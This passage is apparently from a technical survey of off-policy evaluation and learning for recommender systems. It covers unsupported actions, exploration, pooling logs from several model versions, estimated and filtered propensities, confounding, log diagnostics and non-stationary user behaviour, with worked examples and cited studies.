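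Overestimates can substantially reduce reward in the meantime. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues simulated a service that assigns labels to Wikipedia articles. The logging policy could use 8,000 labels, and another 2,000 were new. A learner that relied on its reward model for all 10,000, with some added encouragement to choose at random, received between 56% and 84% of the logging policy's reward, and did worst when the logging policy was already good.

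Items new to the catalogue are harder to handle than items that lack support only in some contexts, because the logs have no record of them for any listener. In *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026) rely on features that new and old items share. Their example is a film thumbnail described by its characters and the position and size of its title. A new thumbnail may combine features that the service has shown only separately.

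Suppose a thumbnail with a small title at the top succeeds 50% of the time, a large title at the top 55%, and a small title at the bottom 60%. If the effects of size and position simply add up, a large title at the bottom should succeed 65% of the time, although no log contains one. An existing estimator for combinations of features is unbiased if the effects add up and the logging policy gives every feature value some probability in every context. The effects don't add up if, for example, a large title at the bottom hides an actor's face. Kishimoto and colleagues allow for some interactions between features, and combine the resulting estimate with a doubly robust one for existing items. The weight on each estimate controls how readily the policy selects new items. In their simulations, the combined method chose new items while keeping overall performance satisfactory, whereas most existing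 methods could not choose them.

For very large catalogues, Aouali's method shares information across items through a statistical model in which a few hidden factors influence many items' rewards. The learned policy's expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even without full support. This result averages over problems that fit the model, so it does not apply to a service whose items behave differently. The method's advantage over modelling each item separately grew with the number of items. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other domains, such as other countries, to handle deterministic logging policies and new actions. Logs from a country where the service already shows an item can then provide evidence for a country where it does not, to the extent that users in the two countries respond alike.

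### Limiting the share of unsupported actions

Sachdeva and colleagues' preferred remedy allows unsupported actions but caps their total probability at a chosen limit κ. To measure that total without running the old policy, they use a simple identity:

expected average weight + support divergence = 1

If π_0 shows only A and the new policy shows B 30% of the time, every record has a weight of 0.7, so the average weight falls 0.3 short of 1. This shortfall is the support divergence. In a finite log, chance also moves the average, and the guarantee that bounds this error is loose. If the smallest nonzero propensity is 0.01 and the allowed error is 0.05, the guarantee requires about 7.4 million records for 95% confidence.

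They compared the remedies on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and on credit-card fraud data. They created unsupported actions by setting every logging probability below 0.01 to zero. Plain IPS got worse as the share of unsupported actions rose, and much worse when they shifted the rewards to run from −1 to 0. Barring unsupported actions also did poorly, probably because it often barred the best action, and this method improved least with more data.

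Doubly robust estimation and a cap on unsupported actions both did well on the two datasets. When Sachdeva and colleagues hid some input features from the reward model, doubly robust estimation did much worse, but the cap was unaffected because it uses no reward model. On CIFAR-10, the capped method's accuracy was 88.4% with 43% of actions unsupported and 84.7% with 81% unsupported. To choose the strength of the cap for these results, the researchers treated unsupported actions as if they earned about as much as the rarest logged ones.

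All of these tests involved a single round of training. Over several rounds, the set of actions can grow under the cap, since each version can put up to κ of its probability on items its predecessor never showed. But the log contains no evidence about which of those items are worth showing. If π_0 shows only A, a policy that shows B with probability b has an IPS estimate of 0.5(1 − b), so the learner sets b to zero. Engineers enforce the cap by shifting every reward by a constant, and if the shift makes A's average reward negative, the learner raises b as far as the cap allows. B's success rate affects neither result. With κ at 5%, the second outcome would give B about 50 displays in the next 1,000 records, and ordinary weighting could be used from then on.

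### Small steps from the deployed version

Other methods limit how far each version can move from its predecessor, whether or not any action lacks support. Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, argue that this suits services that retrain often. The deployed version is usually decent, so a series of small, reliable improvements is enough. Their method subtracts β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one from the value. The best policy under this objective is

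π_(k+1)(a | x) ∝ π_k(a | x) exp(r(x, a) / β)

The learner can approximate this update by imitating logged actions with weights based on exp(r/β), which requires no propensities. A smaller β allows a larger change in the policy at each retraining. In the two-item service, β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of B's share to A's by 2.7 at each retraining, and B overtakes A at the third. With β = 1, B overtakes A at the 22nd.

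These figures assume that the exponent contains an action's average reward, which a model has to estimate. If engineers use each record's own reward of 0 or 1 instead, no choice of β raises the multiplier above 1.2, the figure for the reward-weighted rule. Like that rule, local policy improvement leaves an item with zero probability at zero. It avoids extreme weights but does not restore lost actions.

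Liang and Vlassis tested it on 53 million Netflix film ratings. A model of which films people rated served as the logging policy, and another model filled in the missing ratings. The table shows the predicted reward of each policy's top choice and the policy's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the logging policy. This measure is related to KL divergence and cannot exceed 0.69.

| Policy | Predicted reward | Divergence |
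|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.696 | – |
| Reward-weighted imitation | 0.727 | 0.094 |
| IPS, weights clipped at 30 | 0.690 | 0.504 |
| Local policy improvement, β = 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.223 |
| Local policy improvement, β = 0.1 | 0.739 | 0.118 |
| Local policy improvement, β = 1,000 | 0.698 | 0.081 |

IPS moved much further from the logging policy than any other method, with no gain in reward. Liang and Vlassis put little weight on the exact ranking of the methods by reward, because the ratings are partly imputed. The divergences do show that β controls how far the new policy moves from the logging policy, whereas clipped IPS offered no comparable control.

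For search engines and other services that display ranked lists, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, measure the step by *exposure*, the probability that a user looks at a document. A whole ranking has a tiny propensity because so many rankings are possible, but a document's exposure is usually much larger. Two rankings can also give documents similar exposure even if they place almost all of them differently. The learner maximises the exposure-weighted estimate minus

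√( (Z/N) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × d )

where N is the number of logged interactions, Z is the total exposure in a list, and d measures the mismatch between the new and old exposures. The penalty is large when data are scarce and fades as the log grows. After a single click on a low-ranked document, plain IPS moves that document to the top, while this method moves it up slightly.

Gupta and colleagues simulated clicks on three public search datasets, with a production ranker trained on 3% of the human relevance judgements. The next table shows how many logged interactions each method needed to match that ranker.

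| Dataset | IPS | Exposure-based risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Webscope | 1,100 | 125 |
| MSLR-WEB30k | 10,000 | 350 |
| Istella | 11,000 | 400 |

The new method needed 89% to 97% fewer interactions to match the production ranker's score, mainly because it stayed close to that ranker. These savings therefore measure how much sooner the method is safe to deploy, rather than how much sooner it brings an improvement. After a billion interactions, the two methods had equal scores, well above the production ranker's. On Yahoo! Webscope, for example, both scored 0.730 on a standard ranking measure, compared with 0.677 for the production ranker.

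The simulated users looked only at the top five results, so a document that the production ranker never placed there received no exposure and no clicks. The formula for d makes the penalty infinite if such a document is given any exposure. Like local policy improvement, the method protects users from rash changes but also keeps excluded items excluded.

### Trying unsupported actions on purpose

Without assumptions about how similar an untried action is to others, the only way to learn how it performs is to try it. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that limits this exploration to actions the log covers poorly. The algorithm computes a range of plausible rewards for each action and takes the action whose range has the highest upper end. It fixes the reward model in advance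 for actions with plenty of logged data, and collects new feedback only when it takes an action outside that group.

If L of K actions have good data, the regret from T' explorations grows in proportion to √((K − L)T'). With 900 of 1,000 actions well covered, this is about a third of the regret from learning about all 1,000 over the same number of explorations. However, the algorithm never updates the fixed models, so an error of 0.01 in them can increase regret by up to about 0.01 per interaction for as long as the system runs.

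Safety guarantees can discourage this kind of exploration. Kiyohara and colleagues first built a learner that deploys a policy only if a lower bound on its value exceeds a safety threshold, which they set at 95% of the logging policy's value. In a simulation with 800 existing films and 200 new ones, the learner never fell below the threshold, but it hardly ever chose a new film, even when the logging policy was far worse than random choice. This is because the bound relies on clipped IPS, which treats new films as having zero reward.

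DEPSUE addresses this by spreading learning over a few deployments and applying the threshold to the average value so far. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and π_1 earned 0.55. The next version needs a guaranteed value of only 0.45, which leaves room to try new items. Users of that version may get service below the threshold, although the average over both versions stays at or above it.

The table gives results from the article-labelling simulation. Each cell shows the policy's value as a percentage of the logging policy's value, then the share of choices that went to new labels.

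| Method | Poor logging policy | Medium | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy plus 5% random new labels | 99.2%, 5% | 98.4%, 5% | 97.8%, 5% |
| Safe learning, one deployment | 109.4%, 9% | 109.9%, 3% | 103.8%, 1% |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 103.2%, 11% | 101.0%, 7% | 96.8%, 2% |

Assigning a random 5% of choices to new labels reduced value by between 0.8% and 2.2%, with the largest loss when the existing policy was best. DEPSUE explored more than this 5% rule and achieved higher value with the poor and medium logging policies. With the near-optimal policy, it explored less, achieved lower value and violated the safety threshold in 2 of 30 runs, so the 5% rule was the better choice there.

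### What exploration costs and how to reduce it

Suppose the operator of the two-item service believes B is better and wants to keep checking. Each display of A loses 0.1 of a success on average. Separating the items at two standard errors takes about 20,000 interactions if the service shows A 1% of the time, and about 200,000 if it shows A 0.1% of the time. Either way, the service shows A about 200 times and loses about 20 successes. A lower exploration rate spreads the same loss over more time, and if the operator is wrong about B, the service would keep losing successes during that time by showing B.

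With a million items and similar margins, showing each one 200 times would take 200 million displays, most of them for items that few people want. Random exploration on this scale is wasteful even when a service is able to do it. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* shows that uniform choice is the best way to collect data only if the designer knows nothing about the rewards or about which policy the log will be used to evaluate. In one simulation with 10,000 items, the policy being evaluated picked among each user's ten best. 1,000 records from a policy that picked among the ten items that noisy predictions ranked highest gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from uniform choice.

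That log leaves out almost the entire catalogue, though. This works for evaluating one known policy, but not for a sequence of retrainings whose later policies are still unknown. For that case, the paper derives a rule that shows each action in proportion to √(E[π(a | x)²] × r(x, a)), where the average is over the policies the designer may later want to evaluate. If the next candidate has a 90% chance of always showing B and a 10% chance of always showing A, the best log shows A 23% of the time. If the chance of A is only 1%, the best log still shows it 8% of the time. The rule optimizes only the accuracy of the estimates and doesn't account for the rewards lost while collecting data, so an operator would probably explore less than this.

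A policy can give every item some chance of being shown without losing much accuracy. In a simulation with 100,000 items and 1,000 records, the most accurate policy showed only the 181 items with the highest predicted rewards. A policy that showed every item with probability roughly proportional to its predicted reward had a mean squared error 28% higher. With 100,000 records, the two policies' errors were practically equal. An exponential (softmax) policy also gave every item a chance, but its error was almost 50 times higher with either number of records. How a service spreads its exploration therefore matters more than whether it excludes the weakest items. Because predictions from little data exaggerate the differences between items, the paper also recommends pulling the predictions towards their average before using them to set probabilities.

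*EnhancedRL* (2024) reports how a live recommendation platform made exploration more efficient. The model's action is a set of numbers that combine several predictions into one ranking score. When the platform added random noise to those numbers, collecting enough data took five days or more, and unusual settings harmed users' experience. The engineers instead drew settings from a range around the existing policy's choice, with limits set separately for each user. They estimate that this was about 210 times more efficient for the same density of exploration. The gain comes from ignoring settings outside the range, so the system would not find a better setting far from the current one unless the range moved towards it over successive versions.

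A system with a large catalogue can also learn about many items at once. Aouali extends *Thompson sampling*, which draws one plausible set of rewards at random and takes the action that looks best under it. An item that has rarely been shown has uncertain rewards, so it sometimes looks best and gets tried. In Aouali's version, items share hidden effects, such as the appeal of a genre, so trying one item informs the estimates for others. When a few effects explain most of the differences between items, the regret depends on an effective number of actions much smaller than the catalogue. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) also tests policies that choose among clusters of similar items instead of individual items. A cluster can have support even when some of its items do not.

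## What if the logging policy kept changing or its probabilities were not recorded?

Engineers can correct a log that several versions of the model produced, and they can estimate propensities that the servers didn't record, but both methods require extra conditions. Retraining often violates the conditions for pooling data from different versions, and engineers may not be able to tell from the log that their estimated propensities are wrong.

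### Two ways to weight a pooled log

Suppose two versions of the two-item service each log 1,000 records. The first shows B with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.01, and we assume for now that engineers fixed both probabilities in advance. *Version weighting* divides by the propensity of the version that acted. For the policy that always shows B, each display of B has a weight of 10 in the first batch and 100 in the second. *Average-propensity weighting*, which an earlier section called the balance heuristic, divides by B's average probability across the batches, 0.055, so every display of B has a weight of about 18.

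Both estimates average 0.6, but the one that uses the average propensity is more precise. Under version weighting, the second moment (the average squared weighted reward) is 0.6/0.1 = 6 in the first batch and 0.6/0.01 = 60 in the second, or 33 overall. With the average propensity it is 0.6/0.055 = 10.9. The standard error is 0.128 under version weighting and 0.072 with the average propensity. The first batch alone would give 0.075, so under version weighting the second thousand records make the estimate worse, because they contain only about ten displays of B and each success among them has a weight of 100.

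Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, show the same effect in an example with one record from each of two policies. With rewards rescaled to a maximum of 1, the variance is 0.64 under version weighting and 0.12 under average-propensity weighting. Discarding the record from the policy less similar to the new one reduces the variance to 0.04. They also prove that, for fixed logging policies, average-propensity weighting never has higher variance than version weighting.

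They also propose keeping version weights but counting each batch in inverse proportion to its variance, which the analyst estimates from the log. In the two-item case, the first batch then gets 91% of the total weight, and the estimate's standard error is 0.072, the same as with average-propensity weighting. In their tests on labelling data, this method did better than average-propensity weighting when the logging policies differed greatly and worse when they were similar.

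Average-propensity weighting requires the probability of every logged action under every model version, so the operator has to keep all the old models. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because the operator controls the code. Yandex's music recommender updates every 10 minutes, and at that rate a 30-day pool of logs would span 4,320 versions.

### When later versions learned from earlier batches

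Average-propensity weights gave a biased estimate in the two-listener example because the second version depended on the first record, and the same happens with batches of 1,000 records. Suppose the second version shows B 90% of the time if B had the higher IPS estimate in the first batch, and 1% of the time otherwise. A comes out ahead in about one first batch in nine, usually because B had fewer successes than expected. The average propensity for B is then 0.055, so each display of B in that first batch gets a weight of about 18. When B comes out ahead, the average propensity is 0.5 and the weight is 2. First batches in which B did poorly therefore get too much weight, and the estimate for always showing B averages about 0.589 instead of 0.600.

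Version weighting is still exactly unbiased here, by the martingale argument given earlier, but average-propensity weighting is more accurate in this example, with a typical error of 0.043 compared with 0.056. The bias of average-propensity weighting also nearly disappears with 10,000 records per batch, because A then almost never comes out ahead by chance.

Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, call this error *cross-time bias*. They study reinforcement learning, where each record is a whole sequence of actions. They avoid the bias by using version weights with fixed coefficients for each batch. To keep the weights bounded, they replace each weight w with 1/((1 − λ)/w + λ), which cannot exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.05, weights of 10 and 100 become 6.9 and 16.8. This adds another bias, which the analyst can control through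 λ.

Version weights do not remove the bias that arises when the policy under evaluation was itself learned from the log, which Montenegro and colleagues call *target bias*. PAC-Bayesian bounds handle this bias by holding for all policies at once. In *Reusing Historical Trajectories in Natural Policy Gradient via Importance Sampling*, Lin, Wang and Zhou (2024) prove that the bias from reusing old records eventually becomes negligible in a related learning method.

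Statisticians met the same difficulty when estimating averages from simulated samples. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009) introduced a procedure that improves its sampling distribution each round and reweights all past samples using every distribution so far. Marin, Pudlo and Sedki point out in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2012) that these weights create long-lasting dependence between samples, and a bias that no theory had controlled. To prove that the estimates converge to the right answer, they modified the procedure. Their version fits each new distribution to the latest sample alone, using ordinary weights, and increases the sample size each round. It uses weights based on all the distributions only in the final calculation.

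In *Consistent Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling and Controlled Diffusions*, Thijssen and Kappen (2018) prove that version weighting converges no matter how the distributions adapt, as long as the weighted values do not become too extreme. They still expect average weighting to perform better in most applications, because a few huge weights from a poor distribution can dominate a version-weighted estimate. As a compromise, they propose using version weights and discarding the oldest batches, for example the first half.

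Discarding old batches makes sense if each round samples better than the last. It can fail when a recommender shows an item less and less often. In the example with fixed probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, the older batch holds about 100 of the 110 displays of B. Using the data to choose which batches to keep also creates new dependence, so Thijssen and Kappen's proof no longer applies.

An operator who wants a guarantee after every retraining therefore needs version weights, which Haddouche and Sakhi use in their bounds. Average-propensity weights are reasonable for a single estimate from large batches, where they can greatly reduce variance and their bias is likely to be small.

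### Estimating propensities that nobody recorded

Version weighting is impossible if the servers recorded no propensities. It also fails if each version always shows its top-scoring item, because every propensity is then 0 or 1. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, propose treating the changes between versions as random choices. If a system always shows A on Monday and always shows B on Tuesday, and both days have equal traffic, each item gets a propensity of 0.5. In general, they estimate how often each action appeared in each context over the whole period, and replace any estimate below a threshold τ with τ. They prove that the result has the same expected value as if one fixed policy, the average of all the versions, had made every choice.

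The proof requires the mix of contexts and the responses to stay the same throughout the period. Suppose a service always shows A in December and always shows B in January, and every item's success rate is 15 percentage points lower in January. The log then shows 50% for A and 45% for B, although B would have done better in either month. Changes in availability can also distort the estimates. Strehl and colleagues give the example of an ad whose budget runs out after the first day. On the second day's records, a policy that always shows this ad gets an estimated value of zero, even if the ad is better than its replacement.

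The proof also assumes that the versions do not depend on the data used to evaluate the new policy. Retraining breaks this assumption whenever a service switches from A to B because A did badly in the log. Strehl and colleagues leave this case open and say that when propensities are unknown, no estimator can in general handle a policy that both adapts to past outcomes and responds to context.

Treating a changing deterministic system as random is justified if the reason for the change was unrelated to the logged outcomes and the periods are otherwise comparable. A scheduled software release might qualify. An A/B test is safer because it assigns users to versions at random and runs the versions at the same time. If half the users get a version that always shows A and the other half get one that always shows B, the propensities are exactly 0.5.

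If an estimated propensity p differs from the true one, the two no longer cancel in the IPS proof, and the action's contribution to the estimate is multiplied by π_0(a)/p(a). Suppose π_0 shows B 10% of the time and engineers estimate 12%. The estimate for always showing B then averages 0.50, while the estimate for always showing A averages 0.5 × 0.90/0.88, or 0.51, so an error of two percentage points reverses the ranking. If the engineers had estimated 8%, the estimate for B would average 0.75.

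Strehl and colleagues prove that, for actions shown at least as often as the floor τ, the bias is at most the typical error in the propensities divided by τ. With an error of 0.02 and a floor of 0.05, the bias is at most 0.4. Raising the floor lowers this limit but adds clipping bias.

They tested the method on about a month of an online advertising company's records, covering 880,000 ads and 3.4 million web pages. They estimated an ad's propensity on a page as the share of visits to that page in which the ad appeared. With τ = 0.05, the learned policy had an estimated 1.32 clicks per 100 visits, compared with 1.11 for choosing at random among the ads that had appeared on the page. A policy from ordinary regression, which could pick any ad, got no clicks on a smaller test set because its choices were implausible. The company's own system got 2.13 clicks per 100 visits. That figure is not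 directly comparable, partly because the floor lowers the estimates for the other policies, but the test gives no evidence that the learned policy would have beaten the existing system. YouTube's engineers, whose live tests a later section covers, also learned a model of their past policies.

### Filters, rankers and mixed records

Propensities can be wrong even when the servers record them. London and Joachims (2022) describe a common cause in music recommenders in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*. After the model selects a track, a separate rule can reject it because the same artist has just played or because the track is explicit and the listener is a child. The log holds the model's probability of selecting a track, which can differ from the probability that the track is played once the rule has been applied.

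Suppose the model in the two-item service picks B 10% of the time, but a filter replaces B with A in half of all contexts. Listeners then get B only 5% of the time, but the log still records a propensity of 0.1 whenever B is shown. The IPS estimate for always showing B averages 0.30 instead of 0.60, and the estimate for always showing A averages 0.53. A later ranking stage can cause larger errors. If it reverses the model's preferences so that an item with a recorded probability of 0.1 appears 90% of the time, each success for that item counts 10 times instead of 1.1 times.

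The remedy is to record the probability that the whole system, including every filter and ranker, shows the item the user sees. This does not restore missing data. If a filter always removes an item in some context, that item's true propensity there is zero and overlap fails.

Some records have no propensity at all. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) notes that a log can also contain feedback on items that users found by browsing the catalogue or following sponsored links. The recommender did not choose those items, so its probabilities cannot correct for how users came to see them.

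Deleting records to save space causes a related error. Lefortier and colleagues kept only a random 10% of the unclicked displays in the Criteo log, so their calculations count each remaining one ten times. The same deletion would shrink the two-item log from 1,000 records to about 559. Without the reweighting, the IPS estimate for always showing B would then be 1.07, more than any policy can earn.

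### Hidden information

A *confounder* is something that influences both the system's choice and the user's response. Suppose half the listeners are fans of B's genre. B succeeds with 80% of fans and 40% of other listeners, which gives the usual average of 60%. The logging policy shows B to fans 15% of the time and to others 5% of the time. If the log does not identify fans, an engineer would estimate a propensity of 10% for everyone. The IPS estimate for always showing B then averages 0.70, however long the log is. If π_0 had instead shown B to fans 5% of the time and to others 15% of the time, the estimate would average 0.50, and B would appear no better than A.

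*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) simulates a stronger case with 2 million records. One item succeeds with 70% of users. A second item always succeeds with one group of users and never with the other group. If the groups are equally large and the logging policy gives each group its better item 90% of the time, the second item has an estimated value of 0.9 and a true value of 0.5. In the simulations, IPS with estimated propensities picked the wrong item unless the logging policy was close to random.

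A company can in principle avoid this problem, because its own system had access to everything that determined its choices. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, by Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at Criteo (2025), shows how ordinary engineering brings it back. In their simulation, a team retrains a click model each day on the previous day's log. On day 2 the deployed policy uses two features of the user. The team then decides that the second feature is not worth keeping and trains the next model without it. But that feature influenced the choices in day 2's log, so the new model misjudges some items and the click rate falls on day 3. It recovers on day 4, because day 3's choices did not depend on the dropped feature. The recovery depends on training only on the latest day's log, since a pooled log would keep the day 2 records in every later round.

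If an A/B test compares a model that uses both features with one that uses only the first, and both train on their combined log, the simpler model remains confounded for as long as the test runs. The combined log can also make the simpler model look worse than it would be if deployed alone. Giving each model its own log solves this but leaves each with less data.

Separate modules can confound each other too. Merkov and colleagues describe a system that multiplies a predicted click probability by a predicted probability of purchase after a click. If different teams build the two models with different features, each model lacks information that influenced the choice of ad through the other. They propose fitting a single model to all the features that influenced the choice. If the live system needs simpler components, engineers can use that model to train them.

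Correctly recorded propensities also prevent this error, because they reflect every feature that the logging policy used. In the example with fans, dividing by 0.15 for fans and 0.05 for everyone else gives 0.60, even if the new policy cannot tell the two groups apart. Engineers can drop a feature from the next model as long as the log keeps the propensities that depended on it.

### What an operator can check

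The most widely applicable check, which Lefortier and colleagues ran on the Criteo log, is whether importance weights average 1 for a policy fixed in advance. London and Joachims apply it to a policy that chooses uniformly at random and to policies that always pick one item. In the filter example, the average weight is 0.5 for always showing B, 1.06 for always showing A and 0.78 for choosing between them at random. Any of the three checks would detect the fault in a long enough log.

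Errors in the recorded propensities can also cancel. In an example from London and Joachims, three items have recorded propensities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 but true ones of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, and the average weight for uniform choice is still 1. Checking each item separately reveals the errors, because the averages are 0.5, 1.5 and 1. But per-item checks also fail when errors cancel across contexts. In the example with fans, B's true propensity is 1.5 times the estimate for fans and half the estimate for everyone else, so its average weight is 1. Jeunen and London prove that errors always cancel in this way when engineers estimate propensities from overall display frequencies, whatever confounder they have missed.

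| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight for uniform choice | Items missing from some contexts | Errors that cancel across items |
| Average weight for always picking one item | Filters that remove or favour that item | Errors that cancel across contexts |
| Each item's share of displays against its average recorded propensity | Items that appear more or less often than recorded | Everything, if the propensities came from those shares |
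| Average weights within groups of users | Errors that differ between the groups | Differences that depend on unrecorded information |

The choice of test policy affects whether the average weight can reveal errors in the recorded propensities. A policy that copies those propensities has weights of 1 even if they are wrong, and a policy trained on the log can have a misleading average because of propensity overfitting. Lefortier and colleagues tested mixtures of the logging policy and random choice. For two-product banners, the average weight was 0.999 when random choice made up less than 2% of the mixture and 0.93 with random choice alone.

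Checking the recorded probability of a rarely shown item takes a long log. If B gets 10% of displays, the average weight for always showing B has a standard error of 0.095 in 1,000 records, so a 10% error in its propensity would be hard to notice. Detecting that error at two standard errors takes about 3,600 records, or 400,000 if B gets only 0.1% of displays. Checking many items also produces false alarms. With a 99% confidence interval for each of a million items, about 10,000 would fail the check by chance.

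Retraining also lets the operator estimate the new version's value before deployment, using records not used to train it, and then compare the estimate with the reward the version earns. A large gap indicates a problem that the weight checks may have missed, such as a confounder. The gap does not identify the cause, since users' responses may have changed in the meantime. A close match is little evidence that estimates would be accurate for policies very different from the one deployed.

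## What if users change, or the model changes them?

The IPS proof assumes that an item's average reward stays the same. This assumption fails if users change, whether for outside reasons such as the season or because of what the service shows them, and correct propensities don't fix either problem. Several remedies work reasonably well for outside changes. But when the model changes its users, retraining can settle on the worse of two outcomes even if every estimate is exact for the users in the log.

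### Old rewards with correct propensities

Suppose item B goes out of fashion, so that its success rate falls steadily from 60% to 40% over 10,000 records, while A stays at 50%. The logging policy shows B 10% of the time throughout, and the servers record every propensity correctly. The IPS estimate for always showing B averages 50%, B's average success rate over the whole log. The items therefore look tied, although B now succeeds only 40% of the time, 10 percentage points less than A. The weights correct for how often π_0 chose B, but not for when it did. Haddouche and Sakhi's bound for changing contexts does not cover this case either.

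Collecting more records of this kind can increase the error. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, assume that a policy's value changes by at most k from one record to the next, and show that the bias of IPS after t records can reach k(t − 1)/2. In the example, k is 0.00002, which gives the error of 0.10. They propose averaging only the latest τ records, which limits the bias to k(τ − 1)/2 but raises the variance in proportion to 1/τ. An alternative is exponential decay, which shrinks a record's influence by a fixed factor each time a new record arrives.

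For item B, the best window is about 2,700 records, with a bias of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.04. If π_0 showed B only 1% of the time, the best window would be about 6,000 records and the typical error would more than double. Changes in how people respond to an item therefore take longer to detect when the service rarely shows it.

Jagerman and colleagues tested this with music data from LastFM and bookmarks from Delicious. They simulated a user whose tastes shifted over a million interactions, matching those of ten real groups in turn. At each step the system chose among 25 items, and the user liked one of them. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimates, multiplied by 1,000.

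| Data and type of change | IPS | Sliding window | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, gradual | 6.03 | 1.71 | 1.54 |
| LastFM, abrupt | 7.79 | 3.04 | 2.98 |
| LastFM, none | 1.18 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Delicious, gradual | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Delicious, abrupt | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Delicious, none | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Discounting old data cut the error by 43% to 74% when tastes changed, but raised it when they did not. The researchers chose the window lengths and decay rates by comparing estimates with true values, which an operator cannot do. Versions that estimate the speed of change from the log performed about as well when tastes changed and better when they stayed constant. The logging policy stayed fixed, so the test did not include retraining.

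### Change points, old data and forecasts

If users change abruptly, an engineer can try to find the break and treat the records on each side separately. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) detects breaks by comparing the average logged reward in the w records before each point with the average in the w records after it. Its guarantee requires that every break change the logging policy's value by at least a known amount and that breaks be more than 4w records apart. For a log of a million records and changes of at least 0.1, w must be about 15,000 for 95% confidence.

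The detector can easily miss changes in rarely shown items. If B's success rate drops suddenly from 60% to 40% while B gets 10% of displays, the average reward falls by only 0.02. The guarantee then requires windows of about 380,000 records and more than 1.5 million records between breaks. If A's rate rose from 50% to 52.2% at the same moment, the average would not change. Hong and colleagues also offer a statistical model of hidden user states, which has no such guarantee but worked better in their experiments. With either method, they learn a policy for each state and, after deployment, switch between policies based on how well each performs. They assume that the system's actions do not affect the state.

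Old records can still help after a known break. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model on the old records, then corrects its predictions with a doubly robust estimator that uses only new records. Outdated predictions then affect the variance of the estimate but don't bias it. Suppose the reward model predicts 60% for B, the true rate is now 40%, and there are 1,000 new records. The estimate still averages 0.40, with a standard error of 0.053, compared with 0.062 for IPS.

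Liu and colleagues reduce the variance further by fitting the new rewards to a constant plus a multiple of the old prediction. If every item's success rate fell by the same amount, the constant would absorb the fall. The fitting adds a small bias that disappears as the new log grows. In several recommendation problems, the method gave valid confidence intervals that were narrower than those from sliding windows. They warn that even a short window can contain enough outdated data to make its interval invalid.

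None of these methods predicts next month's rewards. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) does so using patterns that repeat, such as weekdays or seasons. Suppose B succeeds 80% of the time at weekends and 52% on weekdays, which averages 60% over a week. To forecast a Saturday, the estimator multiplies the weight of weekend records by 7/2 and gives weekday records no weight, so it estimates 0.80 for B. A reward model handles changes that the calendar does not explain, and bias remains only where that model gets those changes wrong. The log must include earlier periods of the same kind, so the method cannot predict an unprecedented event.

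They trained policies on a month of records from the video platform Kuaishou and estimated the policies' value on the following month's records. The reward was the time a user spent watching a video divided by the video's length, so it exceeds 1 if the user replays the video.

| Method | Estimated reward in the following month |
|---|---|
| IPS | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust | 1.15 |
| Trend fitted to past values | 1.39 |
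| Regression | 1.48 |
| Calendar weighting, day of the week | 1.60 |
| Calendar weighting, pattern chosen from the log | 1.67 |

The standard deviations over ten runs ranged from 0.31 to 0.70, so the ranking is uncertain. In simulations where the calendar explained little of the change, the method did about as well as the others.

### An exact estimate that leads to the worse outcome

Methods designed for changes from outside the system can do harm when the system itself causes the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that can do a daily task by walking or running. With rewards rescaled, running earns 1 and walking earns 0.8, but each day of running wears out the motors and lowers all later rewards. Running is better on any given day, so a method that treats the decline as external keeps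 choosing it. If each day of running lowers later rewards by 1%, 100 days of running earn 63 and 100 days of walking earn 80.

The same thing can happen in the two-item service. Suppose people come to like what they hear often, so that A's success rate is 0.3 plus 0.3 times A's share of displays, and B's is 0.5 plus 0.2 times B's share. Assume also that success rates settle at these values before each log begins, every log has unlimited data, and each new version shows only the item with the higher IPS estimate.

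| A's share in the log | A's success rate | B's success rate | Next version | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 52% | Only A | 0.60 |
| 80% | 54% | 54% | Tie | – |
| 70% | 51% | 56% | Only B | 0.70 |

If A starts above 80%, the service ends up showing only A, with a value of 0.60. If A starts below 80%, it ends up showing only B, with a value of 0.70. IPS recovers both success rates exactly in every log, but those rates are for listeners used to the current mix. The value of always showing B depends on how listeners respond once they are used to B.

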